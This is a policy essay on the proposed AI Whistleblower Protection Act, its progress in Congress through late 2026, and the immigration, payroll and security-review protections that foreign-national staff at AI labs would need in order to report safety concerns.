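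Secrecy is a more serious concern at a frontier lab. An employee could take a description of a security flaw to any member of Congress, and a congressional office is probably easier to hack than a lab's most protected servers. A foreign agent might also use a safety report as cover and, if fired, demand his job back. But the bill doesn't stop a lab from firing someone for theft, and reinstating an engineer wouldn't oblige the lab to show her technology that export law forbids her to see. The risk from congressional offices would remain, though an employee can reduce it by describing a flaw in general terms.

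Other opponents object to any new federal rules on AI, or want Congress to wait. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that lawmakers can't rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Neither was speaking about the AWPA, which requires no licence, test or delay before a lab releases a model. The bill had been before Congress for 16 months when Johnson spoke.

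### Where the bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. The following month, 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. As of June 2026, Legisletter still listed the referral as the bill's only action. The House version, H.R. 3460, also has supporters from both parties.

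In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covered independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment added contractors.

In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the AWPA by unanimous consent, which skips the usual steps but fails if any senator objects. Legal 500 reported in November that the bill was still pending, without naming who had objected. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. One was probably Mark Warner's, which a Republican objection stopped (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The other may have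 been Grassley's, which would mean that a member of his own party blocked it.

Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks between Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and AWPA co-sponsor Amy Klobuchar on a different AI safety bill had also stalled by then.

A rival House plan also included whistleblower protections. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-sponsors the AWPA in the House, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. They later split the draft into separate bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) and put its rules for the most powerful models into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. According to summaries, the FRONTIER Act covers risk plans, incident reports and outside reviews, but it is unclear whether it kept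 the draft's whistleblower terms.

The two plans could work well together, because the FRONTIER Act would give frontier labs new federal duties, and under the AWPA a breach of any of them would be an "AI violation" that staff could report. Without the AWPA or similar terms, the FRONTIER Act could leave staff worse off. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would give way to federal rules. An engineer in California could then have fewer state-law violations to report and no new federal protection. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan has since been reworking the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

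At the start of December 2026, lawmakers were still arguing over what to put in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, particularly new limits on chip exports to China. It is not yet known whether the final text will include the whistleblower amendment. If Congress leaves it out and doesn't pass the AWPA separately, the AWPA will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, so Grassley will no longer chair a committee. President Trump could still veto the bill.

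## Which further protections would foreign-national staff need?

Even with the AWPA in force, the engineer could win double back pay but have to leave the country before collecting it. The bill restricts her employer but contains no instructions for immigration officials. Advocates have drafted amendments that would fix part of this. Rules that governments wrote for miners, pilots and suspected terrorists suggest other remedies, though nobody seems to have proposed them for AI labs.

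### Naming immigration harm as retaliation

The AWPA forbids dismissing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting a whistleblower, or discriminating against one in any other way. A court would probably apply that general ban to a lab that dropped an engineer's visa petition to punish her. Gitau and colleagues would make this explicit by adding "any action affecting the covered individual's immigration status" to the bill's list of forbidden conduct. Withdrawing or not renewing a visa petition would then count as retaliation if the lab did it in response to a protected report.

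They argue that without their wording, the bill would leave a powerful deterrent in place for visa holders. The wording would help if a manager hinted that the company might drop a visa holder's green card case, because California's immigration sections may not cover such a hint. California, New York and Illinois provide a partial precedent, since they already treat threats to call the immigration authorities as retaliation.

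An employer could object that federal rules require it to report the end of an H-1B job, so obeying them would risk a second offence. The amendment answers most of this objection by covering only withdrawals made because of a protected report. Congress could address the rest by exempting notices that immigration law requires.

The engineer has more reason to worry that the sentence on withdrawn petitions covers only "nonimmigrant" status (temporary visas such as the H-1B), which leaves out her green card petition. The broader phrase about "any action" probably covers that petition too, but Congress could easily name both petitions.

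### Keeping the right to stay during a claim

Treating the withdrawal as retaliation would give her a claim, but it might take years to decide. She would need permission to stay, and preferably to work, in the meantime.

A longer grace period would be the simplest protection. In 2023 a presidential advisory commission on Asian Americans recommended 180 days, which is also how long an AWPA complainant might have to wait before going to court. The engineer wouldn't have to prove anything or tell immigration officials that she had reported her lab. But she couldn't work during the grace period, and DHS wants to abolish the current 60-day one.

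Shen argues that DHS overstates its legal case for abolishing the 60-day period, because the department has statutory power to set the "time and conditions" of a temporary worker's admission. He asks DHS to withdraw the proposal or at least narrow it. One narrower rule would keep the 60 days for workers who have filed a retaliation complaint.

An existing work permit fits the engineer well. USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025) lists a "compelling circumstances" permit among the ways a dismissed worker may stay beyond 60 days. It is for people who have an approved immigrant petition and are waiting in a green card queue, as she is. When DHS created the permit in 2016, it gave employer retaliation as an example of compelling circumstances. The permit lasts a year and is renewable.

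USCIS can refuse it at its discretion, though, and has archived the page that advertised it. She would also have to apply while still in visa status or a grace period. If DHS abolishes the grace period, she would need to apply before the lab dismissed her. A colleague whose immigrant petition was still pending couldn't apply.

USCIS can excuse a loss of status that follows retaliation for reporting H-1B violations. DHS could also extend that rule to other protected reports without waiting for Congress, though nothing suggests that it plans to.

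### What happened to deferred action

Deferred action is an official decision not to deport someone for a limited time. Harris reports in *Without DALE, Employers Gain More Power to Exploit Workers* that DHS had for decades occasionally used such protections for witnesses in labour and civil-rights cases. In January 2023 it created a formal programme, Deferred Action for Labor Enforcement (DALE). Workers involved in a labour investigation could get four years of protection and a work permit. About 7,700 people had received this protection by October 2024.

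DALE no longer exists. USCIS archived its web page four days after President Trump's second inauguration and later drafted a new application form without the labour option, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025). An unnamed source told Bloomberg Law that USCIS had also ended protection for a handful of people who already had it, at the immigration enforcement agency's request. Documented's *The End of DALE Program Leaves Immigrant Workers Exposed to Abuse* describes a New York worker whose lawyers were planning her application when the programme closed.

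In May 2026 USCIS restricted deferred action further. Its policy alert, *Deferred Action as an Extraordinary Use of Prosecutorial Discretion* (2026), reserves it for extraordinary individual cases and rules out grants to whole groups unless a law or regulation requires them. The engineer could still request it, but would have to show more than the hardship that anyone facing deportation suffers.

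Deferred action might also hurt her later. Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2026) notes that USCIS replaced guidance that did not count time on deferred action as unlawful presence. More than 180 days of unlawful presence can bar a person from returning to the United States for years. She would need an immigration lawyer's advice before accepting deferred action.

### The POWER Act and the proposed two-year stay

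Because USCIS makes an exception for protection that a law requires, Congress could add protection by passing such a law. The POWER Act, introduced in the House in March 2023, would have done this. According to the text in Bill Sponsor's *POWER Act* (2023), the bill would have opened the U visa, which is for victims of certain crimes who help investigators, to workers with a "workplace claim" who could show serious abuse, or extreme hardship if deported. A worker already in deportation proceedings who had filed a claim could have stayed and worked until the claim was resolved.

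The bill defines a workplace claim as one about a work-related injury or illness, or a breach of labour law, so a warning about a dangerous model wouldn't qualify. The engineer's complaint that the lab fired her for giving the warning might qualify, because section 1102.5 is part of California's Labor Code. A lab would reply that the bill's examples concern matters such as wages, family leave and discrimination.

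The POWER Act would also have let workers without legal status get back pay and reinstatement. That would have weakened any argument from *Hoffman Plastic* that a lab owes nothing for the months after an engineer loses her visa. But Congress Docket's *POWER Act* (2023) shows that the House sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced and took no further action.

Gitau and colleagues modelled their own amendment on the POWER Act, which they call a direct precedent. The amendment would require DHS to give a whistleblower a work permit and a stay of removal (a halt to deportation) for up to two years, both renewable while her AWPA complaint was pending. Congress never passed the POWER Act, so it is a precedent only for the drafting.

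They write that protection should come from filing a complaint rather than winning it, yet their wording would also require her to make a "credible showing" to the secretary of homeland security that retaliation had put her status at risk. Some filter is sensible, but this one leaves the decision to the department that ended DALE and wants to end the grace period. The Department of Labor would already have her complaint and could judge whether it was credible. DHS could then have a fixed time, such as 14 days, to issue the permit.

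A work permit and a stay would not replace her visa. She could work for another lab, but if she left the country she might be unable to return. To go back to H-1B status, she might have to leave and apply at a consulate, and her new employer could then have to pay the disputed $100,000.

| Option | Could she work? | How long could she stay? | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present grace period | Only once a new employer files | Up to 60 days | In force, but DHS wants to abolish it |
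| Longer grace period | Only once a new employer files | Up to 180 days | Recommended in 2023, not adopted |
| "Compelling circumstances" permit | Yes | One year, renewable | Exists, at USCIS's discretion |
| DALE | Yes | Four years | Ended |
| POWER Act | Yes | Until the claim ended, or longer | Never left committee |
| Gitau and colleagues' amendment | Yes | Two years, renewable during the complaint | Proposed, not in the AWPA |

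### Keeping her on the payroll

Mining law offers a remedy that depends less on immigration officials. Gitau and colleagues cite the federal Mine Act as a precedent for court orders that protect a whistleblower while her case continues. Under the act, if the Department of Labor finds that a miner's retaliation complaint isn't frivolous, an independent commission must order the company to take him back until the case ends. Companies often agree to pay the miner while he stays away from the mine, an arrangement lawyers call economic reinstatement.

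Economic reinstatement would suit AI labs, though nobody seems to have proposed it for them. The engineer would receive her salary but have no access to the models. USCIS has typically treated the last day of pay as the end of a job, so she would have a good argument that her 60-day grace period had not begun. DHS would need to confirm this, because an official could fairly doubt that an H-1B allows someone to spend a year at home on full pay.

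The lab would be paying someone who might lose her case. Six months of pay, excluding equity, would cost roughly $120,000 to $156,000 at the median that Anthropic's engineers report. That is trivial for a frontier lab but would be a noticeable expense for a start-up with 20 employees, so Congress could limit the duty to large companies.

### Reviewing a loss of access

A lab can also punish the engineer without dismissing her. It could reopen her vetting two weeks after she reports the test, cite her parents in China and cut off her access to the model. She would keep her job and visa, but she could no longer do her work or see whether the lab had corrected the report.

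An independent reviewer could examine any case in which a researcher loses access within 90 days of making a protected report, the period in which California already presumes retaliation. Her access would remain suspended during the review, which would have to finish within about two weeks. The reviewer would check when the new vetting began, who asked for it and how the lab had treated colleagues with similar ties. If the security team first began looking into her parents the day after her report, the lab would need a strong explanation for the timing.

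Independent review is a remedy inferred from other systems, since Just Security does not propose it. If an agency advised the lab based on secret evidence, both the lab and the engineer might not know why she had lost access.

The reviewer would therefore need a security clearance. In 1996 Congress created a special court for deporting suspected terrorists and allowed lawyers with clearances to challenge secret evidence on behalf of permanent residents. That court seems never to have heard a case. Britain has used cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in deportation cases since the late 1990s.

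A serious weakness of the British system is that a special advocate usually can't discuss the case with the person concerned after seeing the secret evidence, and so may never learn that a suspicious contact was that person's cousin. Courts have reduced the problem in some cases by requiring the government to disclose the gist of its allegations. A lab's reviewer could do the same by telling an engineer that the concern was a trip she took in March 2025, without revealing who reported it.

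Intelligence agencies would probably refuse to open their files to someone chosen by a private company. An agency's inspector general could review them instead, as inspectors general already do when an official claims to have lost a security clearance as punishment. The inspector general could tell the lab whether the recommendation rested on evidence that predated her report. Nobody could restore access that export law forbids, but the lab would know whether it had a security reason for removing her.

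### A channel for reporting coercion

An engineer who tells her lab that an intelligence officer has visited her parents risks her job and her visa. A lab could reduce that risk by guaranteeing her pay, visa sponsorship and a comparable job for a year, even if it has to take her off sensitive work.

No published proposal for AI labs seems to include such a channel, but the government's own clearance rules, SEAD-4, already count prompt reporting of foreign threats and requests in a person's favour. American aviation goes further. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. NASA removes names before sharing what it has learned, so the regulator doesn't find out who made the mistake.

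A lab couldn't copy NASA's approach exactly, because it would need to know whom to protect and which colleagues the officer had asked about. But an outside office could still take the first call and explain what would happen next before the employee gave her name.

Security staff might reasonably object that an engineer being coerced by her home government is dangerous even if she is honest about it, because she might give in the next time an officer visits her parents. That risk justifies limiting her access but not dismissing her. If she were dismissed, the next person in her position would keep quiet, and the lab is safer when it knows which employees are being coerced. The guarantee against dismissal would have to exclude theft.

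A spy might also report a harmless approach to appear loyal. The lab should therefore never treat someone's use of the reporting channel as a reason to relax its checks on them.

Much less can be done for the parents. The United States offers the S visa to people who give investigators critical information about a criminal organisation, and it can include their parents. Congress caps it at 250 informants a year, and a law enforcement agency must request it. The FBI might struggle to show that a foreign intelligence service counts as a criminal organisation. Officials could also let the parents in temporarily on humanitarian grounds.

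Neither route would help if China refused to let the parents leave. American diplomats also have no right to visit Chinese citizens in Chinese custody. A public protest could shame officials into leaving the family alone, or it could provoke them, so the engineer should decide whether anyone protests. Governments can do more about threats delivered on their own soil, as the convictions over the campaign against Xu Jin in New Jersey showed.

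### What the labs' own policies offer

Labs could adopt many of these protections without a new law. Their current policies mostly cover reporting channels and contracts. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it.

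| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policy, January 2026 | Published in full | Details shared, publication promised | Not published in full |
| AI Safety Index score for contract terms that allow safety reports | 7 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 | 7 out of 10 |
| Known details | Anonymous hotline since 2024, and staff may report to government agencies | Explicit statement that secrecy terms can't block safety reports | Internal channels and a ban on retaliation, but some British contracts forbade criticism for life |
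| Known promise to keep sponsoring a visa during a complaint | None | None | None |

Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero on the same measure because they had disclosed no such protection. Published policies can also have gaps, and AIWI found it unclear how independent OpenAI's reporting process is of the company's lawyers, human resources staff and executives. OpenAI also has not ruled out using lawyer-client confidentiality to keep an investigation's findings secret.

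AIWI's criticisms apply to every employee. For visa holders, labs would also need to separate the reporting office from the staff who prepare visa petitions, so that those staff don't learn who has made a report. A manager who wanted to punish the engineer could still ask the immigration team to delay her paperwork, and the team might comply without knowing that she had complained. To prevent this, the lab could tell an outside lawyer who had made reports and require the lawyer to approve every withdrawal or unusual delay of a petition, for all staff.

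Labs could also pay for independent legal advice. There is a precedent in Britain, where a worker normally can't sign away her employment claims in a settlement unless an independent adviser has explained the terms, and employers usually contribute to the cost. An AI engineer needs advice before she reports a concern, and may need it to cover employment, immigration and export law. A lawyer paid directly by the lab might worry about losing its business, so the lab could instead give money to an outside fund that doesn't tell the lab who applied.

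AIWI already offers grants for legal defence and introductions to lawyers, some of whom work free of charge. Its Third Opinion service lets employees anonymously ask an independent expert a technical question without disclosing confidential information. The engineer could use it to find out whether the gap between her results and the lab's was serious.

A lab can't keep sponsoring an H-1B worker it has dismissed, so a promise not to withdraw sponsorship during a complaint would have to include a promise not to dismiss her until someone independent had examined the complaint. If the lab couldn't let her work during that time, it would have to put her on paid leave. Six months would be a reasonable limit. The lab should put the promise in her contract, because AIWI doubts that employees can enforce OpenAI's policy.

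The lab should also make this promise to all employees, because Americans who report a dangerous test need their salaries too. Limiting it to visa holders could prompt American employees to complain of citizenship discrimination.

### Could a spy file a report to avoid removal?

A foreign agent who learned that the lab suspected him could report an invented danger and claim every protection described above. He might gain months of salary or a two-year work permit.

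The lab could cut off his access as soon as it became suspicious, and economic reinstatement would not restore it. None of these remedies would prevent the FBI from arresting him, since a stay of removal only stops deportation. The known suspects at technology companies also seem to have been more interested in leaving the country than in staying. Ali Alzabarah left the day after Twitter confronted him, and prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI had a one-way ticket.

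The work permit is a greater risk, because an agent could use it to join another lab. The new employer would do its own vetting but might not know about the earlier suspicion. Congress could let DHS refuse a permit on security grounds if a reviewer with a security clearance agreed that the evidence didn't depend on the engineer's safety report. An innocent engineer could still lose her permit if the reviewer made a mistake, but she would get a better hearing than she does now.

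The POWER Act would have prevented officials from finding a worker deportable on information from her employer alone. That makes sense on a building site where the boss reports a worker who has complained about wages, but copying the clause for AI labs would be risky because a company's own logs may be the first and best evidence of a theft. A fairer rule would require investigators to check the logs for themselves.

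Ordinary employees are more likely than spies to misuse these rules. DHS counts about 66,000 visa workers who lose or change jobs each year, and many of them could find something to report because the AWPA covers the use of AI in any business. If one in a hundred applied for the two-year permit, DHS would receive about 660 applications a year, which it could handle. But if one in five applied, it would receive more than 13,000, and Congress would probably abolish the scheme. Congress could avoid this by limiting the permit to people who report a substantial and specific danger.

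### When the government revokes the visa

Gitau and colleagues' amendment would require DHS to act when an employer retaliates. But employment law can't bind the secretary of state, so the amendment would not stop the State Department from revoking the engineer's visa because officials disliked her report. The constitutional challenges to such revocations are still on appeal.

Congress could amend the revocation law to forbid officials to revoke a visa because of a protected disclosure, and to let a judge examine secret reasons with the help of a lawyer with a security clearance. No one seems to have proposed this for AI staff. The president would probably veto such a change, and judges might accept almost any security reason the government gave, so the objection is largely right.

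A smaller change might be easier to pass. The POWER Act would have required DHS, after certain workplace raids, to notify the agency investigating the employer and let it interview workers who were victims or witnesses before deporting them. Congress could give the same right to an agency investigating a lab. This would delay a deportation by days or weeks, and the agency would at least hear what the engineer knew. A hostile administration could still instruct the agency not to interview the engineer.

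A lab could help the engineer by promising her a job at an office abroad. Technology companies have long moved people who lost the H-1B lottery to Canada or Britain. She would need a new visa, and the lab might need an export licence for some of her work. But as long as the lab wanted to keep her, the government could no longer end her career there by revoking her American visa.

### The engineer's case again

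Suppose every remedy is in force. The engineer calls a lawyer through the outside fund, and an independent expert tells her that a model giving 14 usable answers is much more worrying than one giving 4. She follows her lawyer's advice to copy nothing, and tells a federal agency in confidence what the results show and where the lab keeps them.

Three weeks later the agency asks the lab about the test. The security team suspects her, starts asking about her parents and cuts off her access. The reviewer finds that nobody had raised concerns about her family before the agency's question. The lab has to restore her access or find a better reason for cutting it off. Instead it dismisses her, claiming that she discussed the test with a colleague who wasn't cleared to hear about it.

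She complains to the Department of Labor, which finds that her complaint isn't frivolous and gets her back on the payroll without restoring her access. If DHS accepts that she is still employed, she keeps her H-1B status. If it doesn't, she can apply for the two-year permit. The lab has to leave her immigrant petition in place, and she can look for another job without rushing to meet a short deadline.

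In the earlier example, reporting gave the researcher a 2 percent chance of having to leave the country. If a year on the payroll raised her chance of finding a sponsor from 80 to 95 percent, that risk would fall to 0.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but it is clear enough that the extra time would lower the risk.

She would still have a lot to lose. Colleagues might avoid her, and a court might not count her unearned shares. She couldn't safely travel home to see her parents, and officials there could still approach them. If she lost her complaint before finding another job, the 60-day grace period would begin.

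She would still be protected if she were wrong about the test, because her belief was reasonable when she reported it. For example, the lab could show the agency that ten of the 14 answers contained errors that would have ruined the weapon, and that its scientists had sound reasons for leaving those answers out.
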